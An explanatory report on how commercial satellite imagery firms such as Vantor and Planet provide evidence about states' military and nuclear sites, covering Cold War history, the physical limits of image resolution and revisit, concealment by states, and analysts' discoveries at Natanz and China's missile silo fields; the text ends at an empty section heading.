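# Commercial satellite imagery firms as private providers of transparency between states

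## How private companies came to photograph military sites from space

Commercial satellite imagery consists of pictures of the Earth that companies take with their own satellites and sell to customers, including governments. The best-known sellers are two American firms, Vantor (called Maxar until October 2025) and Planet Labs. Their catalogues include pictures of airfields, missile silos and nuclear plants, which journalists, researchers, inspectors and foreign ministries use as evidence about what other states are doing. As recently as the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were the only countries with significant satellite imagery, according to *Fighting Proliferation*, a book on the spread of nuclear and other weapons.

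### What spy satellites did for arms control

The United States got its first useful pictures from orbit in August 1960, through a secret programme called CORONA. The satellites dropped their film back to Earth in capsules for aircraft to catch. Twelve missions failed and a thirteenth flew without film. The fourteenth brought back pictures of 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than the U-2 spy plane had photographed in all its flights up to then, according to *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

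U.S. officials had feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The CORONA film showed far fewer Soviet missiles than they had expected, and the fear went away. This is reassurance in the strict sense, meaning a justified fall in one state's estimate of how likely another is to be preparing to attack, cheat or race ahead. The definition includes "justified" because a government can also relax for bad reasons, such as seeing a doctored picture.

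A decade later the superpowers made this kind of monitoring part of their treaties. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side's defences against long-range missiles, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The two are known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Neither provided for inspectors on the ground. Each side would monitor the other with its "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other sensors. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, notes that the term also covers sensors on the ground, on aircraft and under water, though arms control experts consider satellites the most important kind.

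Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The parties did not have to change their ordinary construction practices. The Interim Agreement, whose text the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same two promises. Either side could raise anything ambiguous in the Standing Consultative Commission.

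According to Wilson, the reasoning is that a state that can verify its rival's weapons can be more confident that the rival is not about to overwhelm or surprise it. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter called photoreconnaissance satellites "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs". It helped a great deal that the state that needed convincing owned the satellites, because American analysts never had to wonder whether Moscow had pressured whoever took the pictures.

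### Why the pictures stayed secret

The United States at first kept its reconnaissance satellites secret to protect them. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) traces the policy to President John F. Kennedy, who feared that the Soviet Union, which had shot down a U-2 spy plane in May 1960, would attack satellites next, particularly if Washington admitted to having them.

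By the early 1970s the case for keeping reconnaissance satellites secret had weakened. The Soviets had their own satellites and had mostly stopped complaining about American ones, and anyone who followed the subject knew that both existed. In June 1972 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, urged the White House to acknowledge the American satellites, since that would make people more likely to believe that the United States could verify the new arms control agreements without on-site inspections. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, refused. Two years later the CIA's director, William Colby, pointed out that officials who faced public questions about verification had to either break the secrecy rules or look evasive.

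President Jimmy Carter publicly admitted on 1 October 1978 that the United States had reconnaissance satellites, because he needed the public to believe that it could catch Soviet cheating under the next treaty, SALT II. The State Department later reviewed the reaction and found that the harm some officials had predicted had not occurred. The CORONA photographs, however, stayed classified until February 1995, when President Bill Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images taken from 1960 to 1972, as the CIA announced in *President Orders Declassification of Historic Satellite Imagery* (1995). For most of the Cold War, then, only people with the right clearance could see the evidence, and the public had to take their word for it.

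### Landsat, SPOT and Chernobyl

The US government launched the first Landsat, a civilian satellite, in 1972 to study farmland, forests and rock formations. Its pictures were too coarse to cause much military concern. Even in the 1980s, when a private company, EOSAT, was selling the data, each pixel covered 30 or 80 metres of ground, depending on the sensor. France followed in February 1986 with SPOT, whose black-and-white pictures had 10-metre pixels, fine enough to show individual buildings and streets, according to *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

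Two months after SPOT's launch, on 26 April, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and Soviet officials at first denied it. Landsat 5 passed over on 29 April. Its infrared data showed a bright spot inside the plant, where the exposed reactor's graphite was burning. The data also showed that the water in the cooling pond was all at one temperature, a sign that the plant had stopped running. *Landsat Chernobyl*, a US Geological Survey page, explains both readings. *The Puzzling Problems Of Pictures From Space* (Mauro, 1986) reported that on 1 May all three big American television networks asked for SPOT's pictures and got them.

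Accounts differ on whether SPOT or EOSAT came first. NOVA's *Spy Photos That Made History* describes SPOT's image as the first commercial one that a news organisation used to confirm a major story independently, while the Los Angeles Times, in *'MediaSats'*, credits EOSAT with the first pictures. The disagreement may stem partly from the word "commercial", since neither system was fully commercial. Both relied on their governments for money and guidance, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, and the French state controlled the SPOT satellite while a company marketed the data.

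A year later, a commercial satellite picture became evidence in a dispute over the ABM Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. American analysts had learned from a spy satellite in July 1983 that a huge radar was going up far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a photograph from a Swedish company, Space Media Network. The photograph appeared to confirm the American charge, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *The World* (1987).

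The charge was right. In an internal note of December 1986, now online at George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had already conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. Washington probably learned nothing from the Swedish picture, but people without a security clearance could now check the claim for themselves, at least on the radar's location, instead of relying on the word of one of the two parties.

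People already disagreed about how commercial satellite images would affect conflict between states. Reason (1987) repeated speculation by James Williams, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that commercial space photography "may be an inhibitor to world conflict". Some of the experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted agreed, reasoning that states would know the world could see an aggressive move. Others worried that a broadcaster might reveal facts during a crisis and make it harder for leaders to act calmly, or might misread an image and start a crisis. Nobody could settle the question because the only examples so far were one reactor and one radar.

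### Licences, IKONOS and the mergers

The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that news organisations would pay for their own satellites. It estimated that a small system with 5-metre detail would cost $215 million to $470 million, and that networks would have to pay $35,000 to $73,000 per story to cover that cost, about ten times what they spent on daily coverage. Other customers had more money, and the earliest commercial satellite companies worked closely with the military from the beginning, as Borowitz observes in *War in Ukraine highlights the growing strategic importance of private satellite companies*.

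These companies developed under the U.S. Congress' *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*. Private operators had needed a licence since 1984, but the 1992 act gave applicants better terms. The Commerce Secretary had 120 days to decide on an application and could not refuse one to shield an existing company from competition. Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, singled out the streamlined licensing when he signed the act. Licensees also had to offer any government the raw data on its own territory, on reasonable terms, so that a state could find out what a company had recorded there. They also had to operate in a way that preserved the national security of the United States, which gave the U.S. government leverage over the industry before it really existed.

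A sharp commercial satellite took seven more years to reach orbit. The American company Space Imaging lost its first IKONOS in a failed launch in April 1999, launched an identical one on 24 September and began selling its pictures on 1 January 2000, according to the European Space Agency's page *IKONOS-2*. Each pixel covered about a metre. Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS* gives 80 centimetres for the black-and-white pictures, compared with 5 metres for earlier commercial imagery. At one metre a viewer can tell a car from a bus, though perhaps not from a pickup truck. The pictures were roughly as sharp as the best of the spy photographs that Clinton had released five years before, but they were new and for sale.

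The American companies then began to buy each other. OrbImage took over Space Imaging, and the merged firm became GeoEye in January 2006. In July 2012, according to eoPortal, GeoEye agreed to combine with a third company, DigitalGlobe. MDA, a Canadian group, bought DigitalGlobe in 2017. It already owned the satellite builder Space Systems/Loral, which it had bought in 2012, according to Via Satellite (2025). The enlarged group took the name Maxar.

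The private equity firm Advent International agreed to buy Maxar for $6.4 billion in December 2022 (Breaking Defense, *What's in a name*, 2025) and completed the purchase in spring 2023 (Washington Technology, *Maxar's name is no more after rebrand*, 2025). Advent split the company in two, and in October 2025 the imagery half became Vantor and the manufacturing half Lanteris. Vantor operates ten imaging satellites and is a key supplier to American intelligence agencies. Three American sellers of high-resolution imagery had by then become one, so a government that wants a favour from the industry has fewer companies to ask.

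### Planet and the other firms

Planet instead launched small satellites in large numbers, accepting much coarser pictures in exchange for more frequent ones. By 2018 it had about 150 of them, enough to photograph most of the world's land every day. Frequent pictures make it harder to hide activity between satellite passes. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India reportedly kept its personnel out of view when American spy satellites passed over, and according to press reports that Wilson cites, those satellites covered the test site only once every three days. Planet also photographs places without waiting for a request, so a picture from before an event usually exists.

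Borowitz counts 11 commercial Earth observation satellites in 2006 and more than 500 in 2022, of which American companies owned about 350. Several other companies come up repeatedly in disputes over military sites. Airbus, the European aerospace group, inherited the SPOT business and sells images about as sharp as Vantor's. BlackSky, an American company, flies small satellites that can return to the same place several times a day. ICEYE, from Finland, uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images from radar pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. The American companies Capella and Umbra also operate radar satellites. In China, Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs the large Jilin-1 fleet, and MizarVision, an analysis firm, publishes satellite pictures of military bases with the aircraft and ships labelled.

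Much of the public interpretation of satellite images comes from open-source analysts, who are researchers or journalists outside government working from publicly obtainable evidence. Wilson notes that in 2019 major news outlets ran stories on nuclear or missile activity in North Korea, Iran and Saudi Arabia with these analysts as their primary source. Müller (2023), in *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics*, argues that analysts and states often work together to expose another state, and that the US government in particular keeps considerable control over which imagery anyone can get.

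### Whose evidence is it?

States use confidence-building measures to reduce each other's fear of attack or cheating, often by making their activities visible. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, the countries of the two Cold War blocs agreed to notify each other in advance of large military manoeuvres. In such arrangements, the observed state consents and gets the same in return. A commercial satellite company doesn't need the consent of the state it photographs, so it can reveal activity that no government would volunteer. It also has no obligations to that state and holds its licence from another government.

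Suppose a government fears that its neighbour is building missile silos, buys pictures of the likely sites from an American company, and sees only empty desert. If the company photographs everything and sells everything, the pictures are fairly good evidence and the government can worry a little less. If the US government is the neighbour's ally and could have had pictures of silos withheld, they are much weaker evidence, even if it never did so. In 1987, the Office of Technology Assessment imagined a similar case, in which the US government asked EOSAT to stop distributing data for a few days during a crisis and EOSAT agreed. In 2026, during the war with Iran, American firms withheld imagery for much longer than that. Can evidence from a private firm reassure a state when other states can influence that firm?

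## What a satellite image can and cannot show

Even a firm under no government pressure can sell only what its satellites can record. Optics and weather limit that, as do people on the ground who know that a satellite is coming.

### From order to evidence

A customer can buy an existing image from a company's archive or order a new one, which the industry calls tasking. The order specifies the place, the dates and the maximum cloud cover. Customers can task Vantor's six newest satellites, the WorldView Legion series, until about 30 minutes before a pass, according to *The Potential of WorldView Legion for the Safety and Security in Europe* (2026), a page from Vantor's European distributor, EUSI. Some customers send orders from their own sites, encrypted with their own keys, an option listed in a data sheet from the American defence contractor L3Harris (2025).

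Next the satellite has to point at the target. WorldView-3, a Vantor satellite launched in 2014, has gyroscopes that turn it toward a target in four to five seconds, according to ESA's *WorldView-3*. Its camera has a row of about 42,500 detectors, according to Apollo Mapping's *WorldView-3 Satellite*. As the satellite moves, the row scans a strip of ground 13.1 km wide, much as a flatbed scanner scans a page. A square scene of that width holds about 1.8 billion black-and-white pixels at 11 bits each. Sending it down takes about 16 seconds at the top transmission rate of 1.2 gigabits per second given in eoPortal's *WorldView-3*. The satellite can take much longer to come within range of a ground station.

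On the ground, software corrects for haze and camera angle, gives each pixel a map position, and often uses the black-and-white image to sharpen a coarser colour one. Vantor advertises as little as 15 minutes from collection to downlink. An ordinary buyer who goes through the reseller Apollo Mapping typically gets the files within 24 hours.

*Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes how analysts work out what an image shows by measuring objects and looking at their shapes, shadows and surroundings. A coal-fired power station and a nuclear one both have generator halls, cooling systems and power lines, but only the coal plant has black heaps of fuel beside a conveyor. Shadows matter because the camera usually looks almost straight down. The St. Louis Arch looks like a thin line from that angle, and hardly anyone would recognise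 it without its shadow. Pabian also wants analysts to label each conclusion "suspect" (low confidence), "possible" (medium) or "probable" (higher), because readers take an unqualified statement as certain.

### Two limits on detail

The usual measure of detail is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. It depends on the satellite's altitude, the spacing of its detectors (the "pitch") and the focal length of its telescope:

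ground sample distance = altitude × detector pitch ÷ focal length

WorldView-3 flies at 617 km and its camera has a focal length of 16 metres, so its advertised pixel size of 0.31 metres implies that its detectors are spaced about 8 micrometres apart. That pixel size applies only when the camera points straight down. If the satellite tilts 20 degrees to one side, each pixel covers 0.34 metres.

Smaller pixels stop helping once the telescope's own blur is wider than a pixel. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, an effect called diffraction, so a point on the ground becomes a small disc in the picture. By the usual convention, a telescope can just separate two points when the distance between them is:

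smallest separation ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ aperture

The aperture, the width of the telescope's opening, is 1.1 metres on WorldView-3. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, the calculation is 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 617,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.38 metres.

That is coarser than the advertised 0.31 metres, which is the spacing of the samples. The larger figure is how far apart two points must be for the optics to separate them. Real pictures are blurrier still. USGS's *System Characterization Report on the WorldView-3 Imager* measured a blur of 1.2 to 1.7 pixels, apparently in the colour bands, where a pixel covers 1.24 metres.

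Pixel size can also mislead because sellers may resample a picture. GIM International's *Understanding Spatial Resolution* gives the example of a sensor whose detectors each cover 6.25 metres of ground. Software can turn its output into 5-metre pixels, which adds pixels but no information. But a small object can show up well if it contrasts with its surroundings. Researchers have counted albatrosses in WorldView-3 images, although each bird was only a few white pixels.

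### Trucks, aircraft and silos

American analysts rate pictures from 0 to 9 by what a trained person can do with them. FAS's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces the criteria, with separate versions for ordinary, radar and infrared pictures. Each level corresponds to a range of "ground resolved distance", the smallest gap at which a viewer can tell two objects apart, which is usually somewhat larger than a pixel. *Resolution Comparison* (Pike 1997) gives a simpler guide for vehicles. The table combines the two, with all figures in metres and "radar" marking those from the radar version of the scale.

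| | Detect | Identify | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.5 | 1.2–2.5 for the general type, in a group; 0.25 for a single vehicle | 1.2–2.5 for a row at a known depot (radar) |
| Aircraft | 4.5–9 for a large bomber or transport (radar) | 1.2–2.5 for a large fighter, such as an F-15 | 0.75–1.2 for medium helicopters (radar) |
| Missile silo | 4.5–9 for the roads and fences of a site in a known missile complex (radar) | 1.2–2.5 for an open silo door | No entry |

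Counting objects often takes finer detail than detecting them, because the analyst has to see the gaps between them. An analyst can detect a train at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres but needs about a metre to count its wagons. Missile silos are an exception because they stand far enough apart to be counted at any resolution that reveals them, though an analyst cannot count the missiles inside when the doors are closed.

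Several of these criteria assume that the analyst already knows the place is a depot or a missile complex. Finding an unknown one is harder. Reading a truck's number plate requires detail finer than 0.1 metres, and by the diffraction formula, a satellite at WorldView-3's altitude would need a telescope more than four metres across to resolve it.

### Revisit and cloud

Revisit time is the time between one chance to photograph a place and the next. Buyers can often get more chances if they accept less detail. WorldView-3 can photograph most places about once a day if the customer accepts pixels of up to a metre, but only every 4.5 days if the camera must stay within 20 degrees of vertical. Even when a chance comes, the operator may point the satellite at a better-paying target elsewhere.

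SpaceNews reports that hundreds of thousands of high-quality images are useless because they show cloud. If a satellite passes once a day and each day has a 40% chance of being clear, regardless of the previous day's weather, the chance of a week without a clear view is 0.6 to the seventh power, or about 3%.

The chance of a whole week without a clear day is higher than it would be if each day's weather were independent, because cloudy days cluster. If four days in ten are clear overall, but a cloudy day has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of seven cloudy days in a row is 0.6 × 0.8⁶, or about 16%. Extra passes on the same day help less than one might expect, since the same bank of cloud may cover them all. Some places are also much cloudier than average. Pabian notes that China put most of its second generation of nuclear weapons facilities in or around the Sichuan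 basin, which low cloud usually covers.

Most imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same solar time each day. Operators like this because the shadows match from one picture to the next, which makes changes easier to spot, according to Moric's *Capabilities of commercial satellite Earth observation systems and applications for nuclear verification*. It also makes the passes easy to predict. The sharpest commercial satellites usually pass at around 10:30 in the morning, according to EUSI's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). Four of the six WorldView Legion satellites instead fly in tilted orbits and photograph places between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south at varying hours. That band includes Iran and North Korea but not Russia's missile silos, which are all farther north.

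### Radar, heat and colour

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud. The satellite records echoes along a stretch of its orbit and combines them as if one much larger antenna had received them all. This avoids the severe blur that diffraction would otherwise cause, since radar waves are far longer than light waves. With a 3-centimetre wavelength and a 5-metre antenna at 600 km, the blur would be over 4 km wide.

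Radar images take practice to read. In an International Atomic Energy Agency example that Pabian reproduces, metal fences and roof edges facing the radar appear bright, while the far sides of the buildings are completely black. A fence that barely shows in an ordinary photograph can be obvious on radar, which helps an analyst find the perimeter of a guarded site.

Thermal sensors record heat, which can show whether a plant is running. Pabian describes a case at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, where coarse thermal data from Landsat showed a warm patch near the uranium enrichment plant. Analysts then checked sharper images of the area and found two banks of cooling units. The thermal data could not show whether one bank or both were working, but an image from January 2014 showed what looked like frozen vapour beside each. The two sources together were much more convincing than either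 would have been alone.

Hyperspectral sensors split light into many narrow bands, sometimes hundreds. Minerals and other materials each reflect these bands differently, so software can compare a pixel with a library of known materials and suggest what is there. The drawback is that the pixels are large. Those of the Italian satellite PRISMA are 30 metres wide, and anything smaller blends with whatever is next to it. WorldView-3 offers a limited version of this capability, with 29 bands. Its shortwave infrared bands, with 3.7-metre pixels, can also locate a fire through thick smoke.

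Other companies listen for radio signals. HawkEye 360, an American firm, has 30 satellites that can locate a ship by its radar transmissions even after the crew has switched off its tracking beacon, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. An imaging satellite can then help identify the ship.

### What the fleets can do now

The table lists the finest image detail and the coverage of each main fleet. Entries marked 2021 come from Moric's September 2021 survey and probably understate what those companies offer today.

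| Fleet | Finest detail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor | 0.31 m; 0.34 m on the six Legions | 10 satellites; up to 15 passes a day over one place |
| Planet | 3.7 m for its daily survey (2021) | About 200 satellites; much of the Earth every day |
| BlackSky | 0.35 m on its third generation; 1 m on its second | Several passes a day |
| Airbus, Pléiades Neo | 0.3 m (2021) | Two satellites, with four planned (2021) |
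| Chang Guang, Jilin-1 | 0.72 m (2021) | 22 satellites, with 138 planned by 2030 (2021) |
| ICEYE | 1 m, radar (2021) | 11 satellites (2021) |
| Sentinel-2, European and free | 10 m | About every five days |

Planet and Vantor are the two best-known companies. A Planet survey picture can show that somebody has started digging, while a Vantor picture can show what machines they are using. BlackSky is trying to take pictures that are both sharp and frequent, and hoped to have a dozen third-generation satellites in orbit by the end of 2026, according to Payload's *BlackSky Beams Gen-3 Images Home at Record Speed*. Sentinel-2 is too coarse to show vehicles, but its free archive is useful for dating construction. Haze, snow and sensor errors spoil some of its images, according to *Assessment of Sentinel-2 spatial and temporal coverage* (2024).

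The fleets could show far more if they were combined. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, simulated a single fleet of 300 satellites with a resolution of 5 metres or better. It could have photographed China's suspected new missile fields every few hours, in enough detail to detect construction and the loading of missiles. However, no customer controls such a fleet. It would include satellites from the United States, Russia and China, whose governments are unlikely to all agree to the same order.

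Companies plan to narrow the gaps with new satellites. Vantor (2026) has announced satellites with pixels of about 40 centimetres from 2027 and about 20 centimetres from 2029, and expects the larger fleet to pass over some places as often as every 15 minutes. Planet wants to deploy its new Owl satellites, which are designed to monitor broad areas, sooner than planned, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding*.

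### Dating, locating and checking a picture

A company's file records when the satellite took the picture, but dating what the picture shows takes more work. The standard method for dating a building is to find the last image without it and the first image with it, since construction must have begun between the two. Pabian calls the date of the earlier image the "negation date". Researchers used this method on the reactor that Syria secretly built at Al Kibar, and estimated that construction started in about late July 2001. They could use free images with pixels at least 80 metres wide because they only needed to know whether anything was there.

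Shadows offer a rough check on an image's recorded time. On flat ground, an object's height equals the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. If the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon at the recorded time, a 20-metre tower should cast a 20-metre shadow. A 40-metre shadow would mean that either the recorded time or the height given for the tower is wrong. Analysts more often use a known time to work out an unknown height.

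A satellite locates each picture by using GPS to record its own position and the stars to work out where it is pointing. Vantor advertises an accuracy of 5 metres or better for 90% of points. In an American government test of 27 WorldView-3 images, reported by eoPortal, 90% of points were accurate to just under 3 metres. Pictures from different satellites may still not line up. When USGS compared WorldView-3 with Sentinel-2, it found offsets of up to 28 metres, nearly three of Sentinel-2's pixels. An analyst should therefore align the two images using fixed features, such as road junctions, before deciding that anything has moved.

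A second source can also test the interpretation. Near Shiraz, in Iran, a large circular foundation looked like the early stages of Iran's reactor at Arak. Ground photographs and construction websites showed that it was a 30-storey round hotel. More satellite pictures of the foundation might not have settled the matter for months. If an analyst suspects forgery, though, the right check is a picture taken the same day by another company, ideally one backed by a different government.

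### What stays hidden

No commercial satellite can photograph through a roof or a mountain. The Soviet Union put three plutonium reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain near Krasnoyarsk. By 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet centre for making bomb material, so the mountain did not hide the site's existence, though it could still hide what went on inside.

Later builders did more to disguise the outside of their facilities. At Natanz, Iran hid the vehicle entrance to its underground enrichment plant beneath a false warehouse and made an electrical substation look like a workshop. Iraq buried about 1.5 km of the power line leading to its enrichment plant at Tarmiya, because analysts look for a heavy electricity supply. Syria built much of the Al Kibar reactor below ground and disguised the rest as one of the Byzantine forts along the Euphrates.

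People working above ground can schedule their work for when no satellite is overhead. India reportedly did this before its 1998 nuclear tests, and in 2006 a Chinese military journal advised commanders to learn when satellites would pass over. Passes at odd hours make this harder, but a crew that needs only 20 minutes can still finish between passes.

States can also stage what satellites photograph. Russia and Ukraine have both deployed inflatable and wooden decoys, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways. On the FAS scale, telling a tank from a solid decoy requires a resolution of 0.2 to 0.4 metres, about the finest that any company sells. States can also display real equipment that they want others to see. Moric told Scientific American that Russia left a new bomber outdoors long enough for American satellites to photograph it clearly.

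A satellite image cannot show intentions. A column of tanks near a border looks much the same before an exercise as before an invasion. Fuel trucks and field hospitals may suggest that an invasion is more likely, but a large exercise requires them too.

An image that shows nothing suspicious is therefore harder to interpret than one that does. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is building missile silos, and that a good set of images would reveal them nine times out of ten. If the images show only desert, the estimate should fall to about 2%. But if the government is equally worried about a small enrichment plant, which could be in any warehouse, and the same images would reveal it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

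## How independent analysts find and monitor nuclear and missile sites

To find a secret site, analysts outside government usually start with a clue that narrows the search, such as a place name, a rumour, or a picture of a similar site whose purpose they already know. They rarely find one by looking through pictures of a whole country, because there would be too many to study. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, so a satellite like WorldView-3, whose scenes are 13 km wide, would need almost 10,000 square scenes to photograph all of it once. Once analysts have a clue, they look through company archives for construction that fits it and buy or order sharper pictures of the most likely places. Then they compare the buildings with known facilities, work out when construction began, and publish a judgement about what the site is for, which nearly always rests partly on evidence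 from outside the pictures.

### Natanz, 2002

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. It named two "top secret" nuclear facilities under construction, at Natanz and Arak, according to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). The group gave the correct location for Natanz but wrongly described it as a plant for making reactor fuel.

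The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington run by the physicist David Albright, had been looking for an Iranian enrichment plant for about two years. Such a plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power reactors, and highly enriched uranium can make bombs. Albright recalled in FDD's interview *Assessing the U.S. Strikes on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that his team found the Arak site quickly but had to work harder to find the enrichment plant at Natanz. The exiles' geographical information was crude, but the team was able to use it to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, later part of Maxar, and found a picture of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002 (Albright and Hinderstein, *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge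 Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, 2003).

Arak was the easier site to interpret. In CNN's *Experts Believe Iran May Be Developing Nuclear Capabilities* (2002), Albright's colleague Corey Hinderstein pointed out a Z-shaped structure and a general resemblance to heavy water plants in Pakistan. Heavy water slows neutrons in one type of reactor, and Iran had no known reactor that needed much of it. The Institute for Science and International Security therefore suspected that Iran was planning an unannounced reactor, and looked for it without success.

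At Natanz, the picture showed large halls being built below ground level, which could have had several purposes. The Arms Control Association noted that the Institute also used "other sources" to judge what they were. The Institute's report of 12 December 2002 still described the site only as "possibly" an enrichment plant, most likely one with centrifuges. The next morning, in CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), Hinderstein also called it only "possibly" a centrifuge plant and added that the technology could have a civilian use.

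Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Javad Zarif, said he had not seen the pictures but that any nuclear site in them belonged to a peaceful programme. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, told CNN that nothing Iran was known to have done broke international law. The undeclared plant that the pictures revealed was still legal at that stage because Iran's agreement with the agency required it to admit inspectors to a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived.

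In August the American government had declined to discuss the exiles' claims because they involved intelligence. On 13 December the State Department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, described the commercial pictures in detail, pointing to a service road and perhaps three large structures below ground level, some already partly covered with earth, according to Iran Watch's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program*. He concluded that Iran had meant to keep the plant secret. He also said that Washington had known about both sites for months, according to VOA's *State Department* (2002). The commercial pictures let him discuss the sites without revealing what American satellites had seen.

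American intelligence probably learned nothing from the Institute. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis sets out the chronology, relying on a December 2002 article by the trade journalist Mark Hibbs. According to Hibbs, American agencies had suspected for about a year that Natanz was an enrichment plant, partly because of reconnaissance images. They gave the IAEA the coordinates around mid-2002, and IAEA staff then checked the sites on commercial images.

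Lewis believes somebody leaked the same information to the exiles, who garbled it. He has less evidence for the leak than for the briefing. In February 2003 the Institute for Science and International Security said instead that the IAEA knew nothing of Natanz until the exiles spoke. Lewis's version is more convincing because the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, had confirmed the six-month timing to a reporter.

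Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits Hinderstein as the first person to identify Natanz publicly as a centrifuge plant. Albright says that the publicity forced Iran to admit to the enrichment programme, and that the IAEA, which had been nervous beforehand, called to thank him. But according to the Institute's own report of 12 December, ElBaradei already expected to visit in February, after earlier postponements. The publicity may have made another postponement harder.

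ElBaradei got in on 21 February 2003. His team found about 160 centrifuges running without uranium in a pilot plant, and parts for another 1,000. That settled what the plant was for, and the pictures could then help with how big it might become. Albright and Hinderstein measured the two largest underground halls at about 190 by 170 metres each, or just over 60,000 square metres together. They allowed roughly one square metre per centrifuge, which gave about 50,000 machines, and assumed that each could do up to 5 "separative work units" a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort:

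50,000 centrifuges × 5 units = 250,000 units a year

Iran said it wanted 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power, which would need about 600,000 separative work units of enrichment a year, so the size of the halls at Natanz was consistent with its civilian explanation. Yet 10,000 units, 4% of the halls' estimated capacity, would be enough for three bombs a year. Analysts measured the halls from satellite images but had to assume the figures for each centrifuge, and they could not tell from either whether Iran meant to make low-enriched uranium for reactors or highly enriched uranium for bombs. In June 2025 Albright put the number of centrifuges at Natanz at about 15,000, far fewer than the halls could hold, though most were more advanced models.

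The Institute was also lucky to have started looking when it did, because much less was visible by July 2004. Lewis (2004) compared pictures from the two years and showed that earth by then covered the halls and the ramp leading down to them.

### How analysts found China's silo fields

In China's case, the first clue came from Washington. American defence officials had claimed for several years that China would at least double its stock of nuclear warheads, but they gave the public no details, as Kristensen and Korda (2021) point out. Early in 2021 Lewis, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, heard a rumour that China was greatly expanding its force of intercontinental ballistic missiles. According to Müller, he asked Decker Eveleth, a young researcher, to check it.

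Analysts already knew roughly what to look for, because in 2019 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had found new silos at a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. A picture from that August showed a deep hole six metres wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 metres wide. A month later, a shelter covered it. According to the FAS's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, these shelters keep out sand and freezing weather while workers pour concrete, and also hide the work from satellites. But the shelters themselves are easy to see from space. The first ones at Jilantai each covered about 2,100 square metres, and the inflatable domes that came later cover more than 4,000.

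*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) describes how Eveleth found the same kind of shelter near Yumen, in Gansu province, in Planet images with 3-metre pixels. There were about 120 shelters, or 119 by another early count, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour. They covered some 1,800 square kilometres, more than 20 times the area of a typical high-resolution scene. Lewis and Eveleth concluded that finding and characterising the field would have been impossible without frequent images of wide areas.

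"Impossible" may be too strong, because analysts at the US Air Force's Air University found a third field that August in images from the European Space Agency. At the 10-metre resolution of the free Sentinel-2 images, one of the inflatable domes there would fill more than 40 pixels. Once people knew that a grid of large shelters probably meant silos, they could look for more in fairly coarse images. Daily coverage was still very useful for following construction.

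Lewis and Eveleth also used archived images to correct a mistake. They had first told people that construction at Yumen began after February 2021, but older images showed work from March 2020 that they had missed. Most of the construction did come after February 2021.

After the news about Yumen, Kristensen and his FAS colleague Matt Korda looked for other missile silo fields and found one near Hami, in Xinjiang. The table gives the date newspapers first reported each field and the number of silos counted that summer.

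| Field | First reported | Found by | Work began | Suspected silos | Main shelters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June 2021 | Lewis and Eveleth | March 2020 | 120 | Short rectangular domes |
| Hami | 26 July 2021 | Kristensen and Korda | February 2021 | 110 | Short and long rectangular domes |
| Ordos | 12 August 2021 | Air University | April or May 2021 | About 40 | Round domes |

Air University first counted at least 29 silos at Ordos, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. Later counts put the total for all three fields at about 320, so Ordos, which the Pentagon calls Yulin, must have grown to about 90 silos.

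### Silos or wind turbines?

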